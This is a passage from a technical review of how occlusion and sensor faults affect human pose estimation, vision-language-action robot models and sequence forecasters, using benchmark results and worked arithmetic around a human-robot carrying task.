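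A stale value arises when a tracker loses the wrist and repeats its last position, making the person's arm appear to have stopped. When the robot is still, the exact repetition reveals the fault. When the robot is moving, the wrist can appear to move with it if the software stores the last position relative to the robot's camera and then converts it to room coordinates. Two people carrying a table also move together, so in this task the error looks like normal cooperation.

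### Pose models under occlusion

Lino, Santiago and Marques (2025), in *Benchmarking 3D Human Pose Estimation Models Under Occlusions*, tested nine lifting models on BlendMimic3D, a set of computer-generated videos with a label for every hidden keypoint in every frame. They used one animated subject performing 14 actions among various objects, seen from four cameras. An average of 34% of the keypoints in a frame were occluded, but this includes hip points that the labelling marks as hidden unusually often. All nine models had trained on Human3.6M, a large set of indoor recordings with little occlusion, and Lino and colleagues did not retrain them.

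They first measured the errors of two common keypoint detectors, CPN and Detectron2, in images about 1,000 pixels wide:

| Keypoint | Average error, CPN (pixels) | Average error, Detectron2 (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Behind the person's own body | 11.5 | 14.3 |
| Behind an object or outside the image | 19.8 | 28.1 |

The detectors cope better with self-occlusion, probably because their training photographs contain many examples of it.

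In the main test, Lino and colleagues gave the lifting models the exact two-dimensional positions of visible keypoints and displaced only the occluded ones, with random noise whose standard deviation was a fixed share of the image size. The score is the average distance in millimetres between the estimated and true keypoints in three dimensions. Some of the results were:

| Model | Exact positions | 1% noise | 3% noise | 5% noise |
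|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPose3D | 73.9 | 74.8 | 91.1 | 123.1 |
| PoseFormerV2 | 73.2 | 73.8 | 84.6 | 111.9 |
| MixSTE | 69.5 | 79.3 | 131.9 | 175.2 |
| D3DP | 69.8 | 77.5 | 127.8 | 169.3 |
| FinePose | 69.8 | 77.3 | 133.1 | 183.9 |
| DTF, with true occlusion labels | 80.8 | 93.4 | 94.1 | 95.7 |

The models that are most accurate on exact input lose the most accuracy as the noise grows. PoseFormerV2 holds up better. Lino and colleagues attribute this to its compact description of movement by frequency, which suppresses fast jitter. Changing the dataset also has a large effect. MixSTE had an average error of 40.9 mm on Human3.6M with detected keypoints, and 69.5 mm on BlendMimic3D even with exact keypoints.

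The test is a limited guide to real occlusion for two reasons. Noise of 3% displaces a keypoint by about 38 pixels on average, while the detectors typically miss by 20 to 28 pixels when an object is in the way. The realistic average therefore lies between the 1% and 3% columns, though some individual errors are much larger. The test also draws a new random displacement for every frame, whereas a real estimator can place a hidden wrist in the same wrong spot for two seconds. A model that filters out fast jitter would have no particular advantage against such a persistent error.

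In a second test, Lino and colleagues displaced one keypoint at a time over 100 frames. Wrists, feet, the nose and the head had the largest errors, and hips, knees, shoulders and elbows had smaller ones. The ends of the limbs were harder to estimate even when visible. Errors also rose when the person was less than about 2.5 metres from the camera, which is rare in Human3.6M. Both findings are a problem for the carrying robot, which needs to locate the wrists of a partner holding the other end of a bar.

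D3DP and FinePose are diffusion models, which start from random values and refine them step by step into a pose. Running them repeatedly gives several candidate poses, which could help when a hidden arm might be in more than one place. They did no better here because every refinement step uses the same two-dimensional keypoints, so if the wrist position is wrong, all the candidates fit the wrong wrist. Lino and colleagues scored the average of the candidates, since picking the best one requires knowing the true pose. Their test therefore does not show whether the candidates spread further apart when a joint was hidden, which could be a useful warning for a robot even if the average pose were poor.

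### Whether the scores are calibrated

Gu and colleagues analysed what a heatmap's confidence should be. They measured accuracy with a standard similarity score, exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance between the estimated and true keypoint and l is a tolerance that grows with the person's size in the image and differs between joints. If human annotators' marks scatter around the true position with a standard deviation σ, then even a perfectly trained network has

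expected similarity = l² / (σ² + l²),
heatmap confidence = w² / (σ² + w²),

where w is the fixed width of the training bump, typically 2 pixels. The confidence ignores the person's size. With σ = 2 pixels it is 0.5 for everybody, while the expected similarity is 0.96 for a large figure with a tolerance of 10 pixels and 0.2 for a tiny one with a tolerance of 1 pixel.

The effect is measurable on COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs. The usual accuracy measure, average precision, rewards a model for giving its better poses higher confidence. One heatmap model scored 72.4 with its own confidence values, 67.5 when Gu and colleagues gave all its poses the same confidence, and 75.6 when they used the true similarity as the confidence. The model's confidence values were therefore informative but ranked the poses imperfectly. A small add-on network that predicts the similarity and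 the visibility of each keypoint raised average precision by up to 1.4 points. Average precision depends on the order of the confidence values, so this gain is weaker evidence about whether a confidence of 0.9 is accurate. Average precision also combines visible and hidden joints.

Evidence is mixed on whether confidence scores reveal errors on hidden joints. *CIGPose* reports that the keypoints its network is least certain about have larger errors than the others on the same person, so uncertainty helps to find the bad ones. *EgoExoMoCap* (2026), a system that tracks a person wearing a headset with the help of another person's camera, found that its keypoint detector could give wrong keypoints high confidence scores under occlusion, for instance when the person was behind furniture. Both findings can be true, because a score that is right on average may fail in exactly the cases that matter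 to a robot. Separate calibration figures for hidden joints appear to be rare, but BlendMimic3D would make them easy to produce, since its labels identify every hidden keypoint.

Scores from different detectors can also mean different things. *Biomechanical Reconstruction with Confidence Intervals from Multiview Markerless Motion Capture* (2025) uses a detector whose score rises with the expected error, so a program that read the score as a confidence would give the most weight to the keypoints with the largest expected error. The method instead learns a curve that converts the score into the width of an error distribution.

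Klushyn and colleagues, most of whom work at Airbus, went further and added a calibrated error region to every keypoint of an existing YOLO-Pose model. They left the model unchanged and trained extra output layers to predict a 2 × 2 matrix Σ, which describes the size and tilt of an ellipse around the keypoint. The loss is the two-dimensional version of the one for a mean and a variance:

½ rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r + ½ ln |Σ|,

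where r is the gap between the estimated and true positions. They then rescaled the ellipses on held-out data. A normal distribution fitted the errors less well than a Student-t distribution, which allows for more large misses. The difference matters for safety. Under a normal distribution, a miss of more than four standard deviations in the image plane has a probability of about 1 in 3,000. Under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a miss of more than four times its scale has a probability of about 1 in 16. Software can then drop the keypoints with the largest ellipses before anything else uses them.

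This looks like the best available replacement for raw scores, and in one application it lets an aircraft's landing software weigh the corners of a runway by how well it can locate them. However, the ellipses come from errors on the training data, and Klushyn and colleagues describe them as specific to familiar conditions, so a new kind of obstacle could still produce a small ellipse around the wrong place.

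### Training with hidden keypoints

A designer can use the training labels to influence what a network outputs for a hidden joint. If the labels include annotators' guesses, the network learns to guess. In *Multi-Scale Networks for 3D Human Pose Estimation with Inference Stage Optimization*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020) used an empty heatmap as the target for every hidden joint, so that their detector learns to give such joints a low score. Motion-capture recordings lack visibility labels, so the team computed them by modelling the body as ten cylinders and checking which joints lie behind one. The method covers only joints hidden by the person's own body.

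Yu and colleagues also hid keypoints from the lifting network during training. They blanked single keypoints and whole frames, each with a probability of 0.2, and removed stretches of 2 to 40 frames. The network learns to fill gaps from earlier and later movement. If the gap comes at the end of the window, as it does on a live robot, the network must forecast the missing movement from earlier frames alone.

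The benefit of masking by itself is harder to establish. Cheng and colleagues used a similar approach and reached an average error of 40.1 mm on Human3.6M, against 42.9 mm for the best earlier method. They tested six other components by adding them one at a time, but for masking they gave example videos instead of a separate test.

Lino and colleagues found that masking can also make a model too specialised. They trained T3D-CNN, which receives zeros for hidden joints along with a marker for each, on frames with different numbers of missing keypoints out of 17:

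| Missing keypoints in training | Error with none missing (mm) | Error with 8 missing (mm) | Error with 16 missing (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 353 | 457 |
| 8 | 154 | 57 | 419 |
| 16 | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 | 74 |

The version trained only on inputs with 16 missing keypoints failed completely on a fully visible person, because a complete view was out of distribution for it. Lino and colleagues recommend training on a mixture of patterns of missing keypoints.

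Real obstacles also usually hide neighbouring joints together and keep them hidden for a while, which random masks don't reproduce. *Occlusion Resilient 3D Human Pose Estimation* (Roy, Badanin and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses masks that overlap from frame to frame. Each mask covers 31 frames of 17 joints and removes about 45% of the positions. *View-Invariant, Occlusion-Robust Probabilistic Embedding for Human Pose* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead estimates common patterns of missing joints from many Internet photographs. Robot builders apply the same principle to whole sensor channels.

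### Telling the next model what is visible

Masking works better if the next model also receives labels showing which values are missing. The DTF model takes a position and a confidence for each keypoint. The original version sets hidden keypoints to zero and fills them in from the nearest visible frame, up to 40 frames before or after. On BlendMimic3D, where joints often stay hidden for longer than the 81-frame window, many zeros remained, and the error rose to 302 mm. When Lino and colleagues gave DTF the noisy positions together with labels for the hidden joints, the error stayed between 93 and 96 mm at every noise level.

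This was the best result in the benchmark at 5% noise, but at 1% noise it was worse than the results of most models without labels. The labels were also the true ones from the animation software. A robot would have to get them from an estimator, which may give a hidden wrist a high score.

For this reason, *EgoExoMoCap* does not use the detector's own score. A small network instead estimates a number between 0 and 1 for each joint from the whole image crop, and the system multiplies the joint's viewing ray, the line from the camera towards it, by that number. The whole crop can show that the person is behind furniture even when the local evidence for a wrist looks strong. *Egocentric Visibility-Aware Human Pose Estimation* (2026) uses a similar method for a headset with two cameras. It predicts the visibility of each keypoint in each view and multiplies the heatmap by it before the three-dimensional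 step. Multiplication works for heatmaps and rays because it makes them fainter or shorter without moving them. Multiplying a wrist's coordinates by 0.1 would move the wrist, so a model that takes coordinates needs the visibility as a separate input.

### When images drive actions directly

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and returns robot movements. It produces no explicit keypoints or scores in between that other software could inspect, so a blocked or damaged view shows up only in what the robot does.

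*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models on simulated tasks with a robot arm. With undisturbed images, UniVLA completed 95.2% of the tasks and π0 completed 94.2%. With image noise and blur added, UniVLA fell to 25.3% and π0 to 79.4%, a 54-point difference that did not appear in the ordinary test. With every camera image black, success fell to nearly zero. When only the outside camera was blacked out, three models that also had a camera on the robot's wrist still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of tasks. A second view therefore preserves a good deal of performance, as long as the same obstacle does not block both.

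Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, distinguish an obstacle in the scene from a fault in the image itself. A robot can look around an obstacle by moving its camera, but a drop of water on the lens moves with the camera. Their Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT) is a network that repairs each image before the robot model receives it. They trained it on 48,660 pairs of clean and damaged frames. The loss combines differences in pixels and structure with, at a small weight, the output of a second network that classifies images as restored or real. The repair takes 10 to 50 milliseconds.

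The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks, by the model π0.5 and the smaller SmolVLA.

| Damage to the image | π0.5 | π0.5 with CRT | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 89 | 43 | 33 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 | 89 | 16 | 11 |
| Random noise | 87 | 79 | 13 | 4 |
| Black lines over 20% | 62 | 89 | 1 | 15 |
| Black lines over 50% | 2 | 87 | 0 | 3 |
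| Water drops | 68 | 87 | 11 | 15 |

The repair restored nearly all of π0.5's lost performance, except under random noise, where it made performance worse. It also made SmolVLA perform worse on clean images and on images with the square or the noise. On a second set of tasks, Meta-World, the repair helped SmolVLA under all five kinds of damage but lowered its success on clean images from 58% to 47%. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest switching the repair on only when software detects damage, which would need a reliable detector.

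The best of these figures probably overstate how well the method would work elsewhere, because CRT was trained on the same five kinds of damage used in the test and on frames from the same tasks. When a black square over the centre hides the object the arm has to grasp, CRT fills it with what the training frames make likely. With ten familiar tasks, that is usually correct. In front of a carrying robot, the same method would fill in a person in a likely posture, and the next model would process the made-up image as if it were a clean photograph.

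Other tests suggest more modest gains. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) evaluated BYOVLA, an earlier method that repaints the parts of the image to which a model is most sensitive. BYOVLA raised success by 22.3% for dead pixels and 7.3% for noise, but by only 4.0% on average over all the visual disturbances. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead retrained the models, first on increasingly severe disturbances and then on clean data. Their 28 disturbances include dirty lenses, views blocked by the robot's own arm and garbled instructions. The success rate of π0 rose by up to 16.5% on disturbances from the training set and 5.6% on new ones.

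A robot can also block its own view in normal operation. Sun, Banh and Niu (2026), in *Embedded Sim-to-Real Visual Servoing*, built an arm with a camera on its wrist that picks up a square block and puts it through the matching hole. Close to the block, the gripper can hide it from the camera while the arm keeps moving, so the software relies on an old estimate of the block's position. If that position is stored relative to the camera, the target moves with the arm. At 0.1 metres per second, it would shift by 14 millimetres, the system's whole tolerance for reaching the block, in 0.14 seconds. False detections can also switch the target to another object. Sun, Banh and Niu observed these failures but did not count how often each occurred. They recommend stopping when the estimate is too old or too uncertain, and rejecting targets that jump, change class or leave the workspace. The arm completed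 35 of 50 trials with learned movements and 37 of 50 with a method that finds the hole by touch.

In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24-031, of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies mainly on cameras and requires the driver to supervise it. The agency had reports of four crashes in which a car using the system entered an area of poor visibility caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another caused an injury. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. The agency set out to assess whether the system can detect poor visibility and respond appropriately, whether similar crashes had happened, and whether Tesla had changed the software in ways that affect its performance in such conditions. Opening an evaluation does not mean the agency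 has found a defect, and a crash rate cannot be calculated without knowing the distance driven in poor visibility.

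## How a faulty reading spreads through a sequence model, and what it costs

A stuck force reading and an invented wrist position both enter the model's input window as ordinary numbers. The model's arithmetic can then spread the error from one bad channel to the rest of the calculation, and the effect can last after the sensor has recovered. How far the error spreads and how long it lasts depend on the type of model.

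### Normalisation over the window

Many forecasting models rescale each input window before processing it, because a sensor's typical level may change between training and use. A common method is Reversible Instance Normalization (RevIN). For each channel, the software computes the mean *m* and the standard deviation *s* over the window and converts each reading *x* to

z = (x − m) / s.

The network works on these values and returns a rescaled forecast ẑ. The software converts it back to the original units:

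forecast = m + s · ẑ.

The carrying model divides forces by a fixed 12 N instead, so what follows applies to a version of it that uses RevIN.

Suppose the force sensor has a bias of 3 N. The mean rises by 3 N, while *s* and every *z* stay the same. The network therefore receives the same input as it would from an unbiased sensor, and the forecast is 3 N too high. Similarly, a sensor that reads 30% low produces a forecast that is 30% low. If the biased channel were only an input and the model forecast some other quantity, the bias would not affect the forecast. This is an advantage of the method, but the carrying model doesn't benefit because it forecasts the same force that it takes as input.

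A stuck channel causes a different problem. Twenty readings of 4.1 N have a standard deviation of zero, so the software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Every rescaled reading is then zero, and the last step multiplies the network's output by that tiny constant before adding 4.1 N. The forecast is 4.1 N regardless of the robot's speed or the person's posture. If the last digit flickers between 4.10 and 4.11, *s* is 0.005 N and the rescaled readings jump between −1 and 1. The force forecast is still about 4.1 N, but any other output that depends on this channel responds to what looks like a large oscillation.

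Clipping shrinks the scale too. For the push that rises from 30 to 80 N and falls back within a second, the true values have a mean of 52.7 N and a standard deviation of 16.0 N. Clipping at 50 N reduces these to 44.5 N and 7.8 N. If the network returns 1, meaning one standard deviation above the mean, the software converts this to 68.7 N with the true readings and 52.4 N with the clipped ones. A spike enlarges the scale. One reading of 30 N among nineteen of 5 N raises *s* to 5.4 N, so an ordinary variation of 1 N shrinks to 0.18 after rescaling. In both cases the fault distorts the good readings in the window as well as the bad ones, until the last bad sample leaves the window two seconds after the sensor recovers.

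Windmann and colleagues measured the effect in SensorFault-Bench, their forecasting benchmark, which divides a model's mean squared error with faulty inputs by its error with clean ones. They added RevIN to four types of model. On average, this raised the ratio for the most damaging fault on all four datasets, by between 0.05 and 0.27, and also raised the absolute error under that fault. The average ratio rose in all three repetitions of the training, although on one dataset the direction of the effect differed between models. On two of the datasets RevIN also made the models more accurate on clean data, so a designer who tested only on clean data would have chosen it. RevIN increased the relative effect of offsets and stuck sensors on every dataset. Windmann and colleagues suggest that the altered window statistics are responsible, which fits the arithmetic above, but they did not run an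 experiment to isolate the cause.

### Recurrent state

A recurrent network carries a state *h* from one step to the next. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a widely used design, the update is

hₜ = (1 − uₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + uₜ · h̃ₜ,

where h̃ₜ is a candidate computed from the new reading and the old state, and the gate *u*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the candidate enters. The network computes the gate from the reading as well, so a faulty reading influences how much of itself the network stores.

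Linear recurrent networks are easier to trace. Their update is hₜ = Λhₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ, where each element of the state keeps a fixed share λ of its old value. An error *e* in one reading still contributes λᵏBe after *k* further steps. At the carrying robot's ten samples a second, this gives:

| Share kept per step (λ) | Error left after 2 s | Time until half is left | Time until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
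| 0.5 | almost none | 0.1 s | 0.7 s |
| 0.9 | 12% | 0.7 s | 4.4 s |
| 0.99 | 82% | 6.9 s | 46 s |
| 0.999 | 98% | 69 s | 7.7 min |

The slow rows are realistic, since Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, used a linear recurrent network whose shares start training between 0.9 and 0.999. Errors also add up over consecutive faulty readings. With λ = 0.99, ten readings in a row that are each 3 N too high leave almost ten times the error of a single one.

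Some networks pass the state through a function such as tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1. This limits the error, but one extreme reading can overwrite the memory. Suppose that h = tanh(0.9 × old state + 0.5 × reading). With an ordinary scaled reading of 0.4, old states of −0.3 and 0.3 lead to new states of −0.07 and 0.44, which are easy to tell apart. With the reading of 4.2 that a saturated 50 N sensor produces, the same old states lead to 0.95 and 0.98, so the network loses nearly everything it had stored about the past few seconds. The error fades quickly in this example, halving with each ordinary reading that follows.

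All of this assumes the software runs the network continuously. If it restarts the network from an empty state for every twenty-sample window, a bad reading stops affecting predictions when it leaves the window after two seconds, however slowly the state decays.

### Attention weights

When a transformer combines the samples in its window into one summary, sample *i* receives the weight

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ),

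where *e* is a score that the network has learned to compute. With twenty equal scores, each sample gets 5% of the weight. If a faulty sample's score is 3 higher than the others, its share jumps to 51%. If its score is 3 lower, the share falls to 0.3% and the fault does hardly any harm. Training fixes the scores only for readings like those in the recordings, so a reading of 4.2 could go either way. The earlier layers also mix samples with one another, which means that a bad sample can alter the representation of its neighbours even when its own final weight is small.

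Attention has two advantages over a recurrent state. An attention model recomputes everything from the stored readings at each step, so a fault has no effect once the last bad sample leaves the window. It can also exclude a sample that a checking program has flagged, even one from a second ago, whereas a recurrent network has already blended that reading into its state and has no simple way to remove it. Neither advantage helps when a channel has been stuck for the whole window, because no good sample of that channel remains.

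### Forecasts reused as inputs

Some models forecast one step, add the forecast to the input window as if it were a reading, and repeat. If the model multiplies an error in the latest value by *g* at each step, then an error e₀ becomes gᵏe₀ after *k* steps. A last reading that is 3 N too high produces an error of 1.8 N ten steps ahead if *g* is 0.95, and 4.9 N if *g* is 1.05. The carrying model avoids this compounding because it returns all ten future values at once.

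The next forecast normally starts again from real readings, so this kind of error ends with the forecast. It lasts much longer if the software fills a gap in the sensor data with the model's own forecasts. Each filled-in value stays in the input window for two seconds and affects the new forecasts made in that time. After a two-second outage, the force channel in the window contains only the model's earlier output. That output will probably look smooth and normal, so a later check will have difficulty detecting the problem.

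### The loop through the robot and the person

A wrong forecast moves the robot, and the movement changes the next readings. Suppose the software sets the robot's speed at 0.05 metres per second for each newton of force. With a 3 N bias, the robot creeps forward at 0.15 metres per second when nobody is pushing. A person can stop it by pushing back with 3 N, because the reading then falls to zero. If the sensor sticks at 4.1 N, the robot moves at about 0.2 metres per second, and the person cannot correct it because pushing back does not change the reading.

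After five seconds the bar has moved a metre against the person's will. The person is leaning back, the robot is moving forward, and the force channel indicates a gentle, steady push. Training recordings of two cooperating carriers are unlikely to contain that combination. Even if the sensor recovers now, its first correct reading might be 30 N in the opposite direction, which is also far from the training data. The model's own error has therefore created an unfamiliar situation that continues after the sensor fault ends. None of the time limits above applies to this effect.

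A policy is a rule that maps readings to actions. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) reports how policies behave in a closed loop. Removing one sensor reading entirely significantly reduced the reward a policy collected, but a version that kept adjusting its parameters at every step partly recovered. In another test, a simulated running robot ran without resets while an offset on two of its readings grew steadily. The version that kept adjusting ran significantly farther before it collapsed.

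Vogt-Lowell and colleagues give a mathematical bound on the loss. They measure, at each moment, how much future reward a policy gives up by acting on readings in which failed sensors show zero. The expected total, with later losses counting for less, is at most

(L_Q · L_π / (1 − γ)) · Σᵢ (1 − πᵢ) hᵢ.

Here L_π is how strongly the actions respond to a change in the readings, L_Q is how strongly future reward responds to a change in the action, and γ is the discount on later rewards. For sensor *i*, πᵢ is the share of time that it works and hᵢ is the average size of its reading. With the usual γ of 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. The formula gives a smaller loss for a policy that reacts more gently to its inputs. It gives the same average loss whether sensors fail together or separately, although joint or long failures make the loss vary more.

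The bound relies on failures being independent of what is happening. This is reasonable for a loose cable, but a force sensor saturates because the force is large. Suppose a sensor drops out 1% of the time and its average reading is 5 N. The product in the formula is 0.05 N. If the dropouts all come when the force is above 50 N, the true figure is more than 0.5 N, over ten times as much. Occlusion also breaks the assumption, since the person's turning can hide an arm from the camera.

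### Memory across short gaps

A sequence model's memory preserves good readings as well as bad ones, and the model can use the good ones when a sensor drops out. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) compares a recurrent policy for robot air hockey with a memoryless one, which reacts only to the present input. Both faced the same 225 shots at each of several lengths of tracking blackout. With no blackout, the recurrent policy saved 99.6% of shots and the memoryless one saved 90.7%. With a 400-millisecond blackout, they saved 96.9% and 33.3%, respectively.

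A second run erased the recurrent policy's state at the start of each 400-millisecond blackout and changed nothing else. Its saves fell from 96.0% to 50.2%. Resetting a network's state to clear a faulty reading is therefore risky, because the reset also discards useful memory. A puck's path over 400 milliseconds follows from its earlier position and speed, so it is easier to predict from memory than the movement of a person carrying a table, who can change their mind in that time.

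Vogt-Lowell and colleagues trained policies to control four simulated walking and running robots. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method of learning by trial and reward. Each sensor, and each of three groups of sensors, could fail or recover at every step. The settings left about 61% of the readings available at any moment. Each policy trained for a million steps with eight random seeds, and the evaluation covered 100 episodes.

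A transformer had the highest median score on all four robots when sensors failed. The memoryless network was often the best with all sensors working, but it lost the most performance on average when sensors failed. The recurrent networks did little better under failures, only occasionally beating it by a small margin. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues explain the transformer's lead by its ability to attend to whichever past readings are present, while every gap affects a recurrent network's state. A gated transformer with recurrent elements also did poorly, which fits this explanation. However, the comparison used the same training settings for every design, so some of the difference may come from settings that suited the plain transformer.

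The title of that paper refers to sensor drift, but in its experiments failed sensors return zero instead of drifting. Each policy was trained with these failures and receives an extra input marking which sensors have failed. Outages are frequent but typically last about one step, because a failed sensor or group of sensors recovers with a probability of 90% at each step. The results therefore support memory as a remedy for brief dropouts that the system has already detected. The experiments do not test sensors that keep returning plausible false values.

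Noronha and Liang (2025), in *MEMBOT*, left out the marker. At each step, their software either passed on the whole observation or replaced it with zeros. They first trained a memory network on expert demonstrations, partly by having it reconstruct the observations, and then trained a policy for each task on top of it. The table gives the percentage of simulated robot-arm tasks completed with different shares of observations available. The memory version shown uses a simple recurrent state passed through tanh.

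| Task and policy | 100% available | 90% | 80% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate, with memory | 95 | 76 | 45 | 9 |
| Slide a plate, without memory | 46 | 35 | 24 | 1 |
| Press a handle, with memory | 82 | 74 | 62 | 7 |
| Press a handle, without memory | 39 | 29 | 20 | 1 |
| Close a drawer, with memory | 54 | 56 | 58 | 62 |
| Close a drawer, without memory | 64 | 53 | 55 | 37 |

Noronha and Liang say that their system keeps up to 80% of its peak performance with half the observations, but only the drawer task supports this. On the other two tasks, the success rate falls to about a tenth of what it was with all observations. When 80% of observations arrive, memory clearly helps on the handle task, where the policy keeps 76% of its success rate with memory and 52% without. On the plate task, both versions keep about half, and most of the advantage of memory is present even when no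 observations are missing.

On the drawer task, the memory policy oddly does slightly better with fewer observations. Noronha and Liang suggest that the arm relies on its position and contact readings during the gaps. Their software blanks those readings too, so a more likely explanation is that closing a drawer takes little more than pushing in one direction. With half the observations missing at random, the average gap is only two steps, and memory that fails on gaps that short will not get a robot through a longer occlusion.

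### Faults in forecasting models

These experiments cover a few policies and one kind of fault. Two benchmarks measure the damage from many faults across many models, but both replay recorded data, so a model's outputs can't change later sensor readings. Their main scores also don't account for how confident a model is.

SensorFault-Bench uses four sets of hourly recordings: air pollution in Beijing, the power output of a wind turbine at Penmanshiel in Scotland, the load and oil temperature of an electricity transformer (ETTh1), and the occupancy of Californian freeways at 862 points. Each model receives 96 hours of readings and forecasts one quantity 6 hours ahead on the first two datasets, or all channels 96 hours ahead on the other two.

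Windmann and colleagues corrupted the inputs with eight faults, one at a time:

- **Wrong values:** a constant offset of up to 0.75 standard deviations, shrinkage to as little as a quarter of the true value, random noise, and a single spike of up to 7.5 standard deviations.
- **Wrong timing:** half the window stretched up to five times, or compressed up to ten times.
- **Lost data:** some channels frozen for up to the whole window, or a gap in all channels for up to half of it, which the software fills with the last value.

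The severity varies at random between harmless and these limits. Most of the faults affect a growing number of channels, up to half. For each fault *p*, the score is

Dₚ = (error with fault *p*) / (error on clean data),

averaged over the range of severities, and the headline figure is the largest of the eight. The table gives it for some of the models, with the errors behind it.

| Dataset and model | Clean error | Worst ratio | Error under the worst fault |
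|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbine, ModernTCN (convolution) | 0.336 | 1.183 | 0.397 |
| Wind turbine, GRU (recurrent) | 0.346 | 1.064 | 0.368 |
| Wind turbine, Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 0.401 | 1.160 | 0.466 |
| Wind turbine, last value repeated | 0.389 | 1.320 | 0.514 |
| Transformer station, DLinear (linear) | 0.438 | 1.251 | 0.548 |
| Transformer station, GRU | 0.664 | 1.064 | 0.707 |
| Transformer station, Chronos-2 | 0.496 | 1.448 | 0.718 |
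| Freeways, PatchTST (transformer) | 0.453 | 1.676 | 0.759 |
| Freeways, ModernTCN | 0.575 | 1.265 | 0.728 |
| Freeways, Chronos-2 | 0.602 | 1.911 | 1.150 |

The most accurate model on clean data is not always the most accurate under faults. PatchTST has the lowest error on the clean freeway data, but ModernTCN has a lower error than PatchTST under the worst fault. On the wind turbine, GRU is slightly behind on clean data but ahead under faults. A low ratio of worst-fault error to clean error doesn't guarantee a low error under faults either. At the transformer station, GRU has the lowest ratio, but it is so inaccurate on clean data that its error under its worst fault is still larger than DLinear's under its own.

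Chronos-2 is a large forecasting model pretrained on other series, and Windmann and colleagues used it without further training. On the Beijing data it was about as accurate as repeating the last value, and on the wind turbine data it was worse. It was reasonably accurate on the clean freeway data, but its ratio there and at the transformer station was the largest of any model. Frozen channels did the most harm in both cases. Windmann and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that Chronos-2 has to infer from context alone whether a flat line is a broken sensor or a steady process, while the other models have at least learned what is normal for the task.

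Two models with similar errors on clean data can differ widely under faults, so clean results may not show a designer which one to avoid. Windmann and colleagues trained PatchTST three times on the Beijing data with different random seeds. The clean errors were 0.338, 0.333 and 0.330, and the worst ratios were 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. They then examined 14 versions from the second run whose errors on clean validation data were within 3% of one another. Four were most sensitive to a single spike and had an average ratio of 2.39, while the other ten averaged 1.33.

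At the transformer station, Windmann and colleagues also had the models forecast only the oil temperature, and only 6 hours ahead. The worst ratios rose to between 5.6 and 7.5, compared with 1.06 to 1.45 for all channels over 96 hours. This is probably because the temperature changes little in 6 hours, so a forecast based on the latest readings is very accurate until those readings are wrong. The carrying robot's task is similar, since it forecasts a person's push one second ahead from the past two seconds of the same force.

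SensorFault-Bench does not directly test saturation, because none of its eight scored faults is clipping. Clipping appears only in a separate set of faults that designers may use for training, as a hard limit between one and three standard deviations from the mean. The closest scored fault shrinks values, but it changes every reading, while a saturated sensor is correct until the force reaches its limit.

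### Faults when a model estimates one quantity from others

MuViS-C, the benchmark by Brandt and colleagues, includes clipping among its ten faults. Each fault acts on one channel at a time, at 20 levels of severity. At full severity, for example, an offset reaches three standard deviations. The nine datasets cover two kinds of air pollution, heart rate from a wristband, battery charge, a concentration in a simulated chemical plant, tyre temperature, and the sideways speed of race cars in three recordings.

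Brandt and colleagues use the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is in the same units as the estimated quantity, and derive three measures from it:

- **Mean performance under corruption** is the average RMSE over all faults, channels and severities.
- **Relative performance under corruption** is that average divided by the RMSE on clean data. A value of 1 means no loss.
- **Baseline crossing severity** is the lowest severity at which any fault on any channel makes the model no better than always guessing the average of the training data.

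These ratios look smaller than those of SensorFault-Bench because they use the RMSE, and doubling the RMSE quadruples the mean squared error.

The next table compares the six architectures over all datasets. In the two error columns, 1.0 would mean the best result on every dataset.

| Model | Clean error | Error under faults | Relative to own clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1.449 | 1.202 | 1.281 |
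| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1.297 | 1.162 | 1.385 |
| PatchTSMixer (simple layers) | 1.889 | 1.705 | 1.395 |
| xLSTM-Mixer (recurrent) | 1.222 | 1.209 | 1.529 |
| TST (transformer) | 1.329 | 1.476 | 1.716 |
| ModernTCN (convolution) | 1.027 | 1.403 | 2.112 |

ModernTCN is the most accurate model on clean data but loses the most accuracy under faults. The two tree models are the most accurate under faults, closely followed by xLSTM-Mixer. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it. Brandt and colleagues attribute the trees' robustness to how they work, but did not test which feature matters. It is likely that trees benefit from only comparing readings with thresholds. If the training forces stopped at 12 N, then 13 N and 50 N fall on the same side of every threshold and give the same output, so an extreme reading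 cannot push the estimate further. A network has no such built-in limit. Thresholds do not help with a wrong value inside the normal range, and trees also lose accuracy under bias and stuck values.

Accuracy often fell to the level of a constant guess at low fault severity. On the tyre data, four of the six architectures fell that far at the lowest severity, 0.05. Only xLSTM-Mixer avoided this drop on any dataset, and it did so on two of the nine. An offset at severity 0.05 is 0.15 standard deviations, which seems too small to ruin an estimate. The stuck-value fault is a more likely cause, because it removes all the information in a channel even at the lowest severity. A drop at low severity may therefore mean that the model depends heavily on one sensor, rather than that it is sensitive to slight errors.

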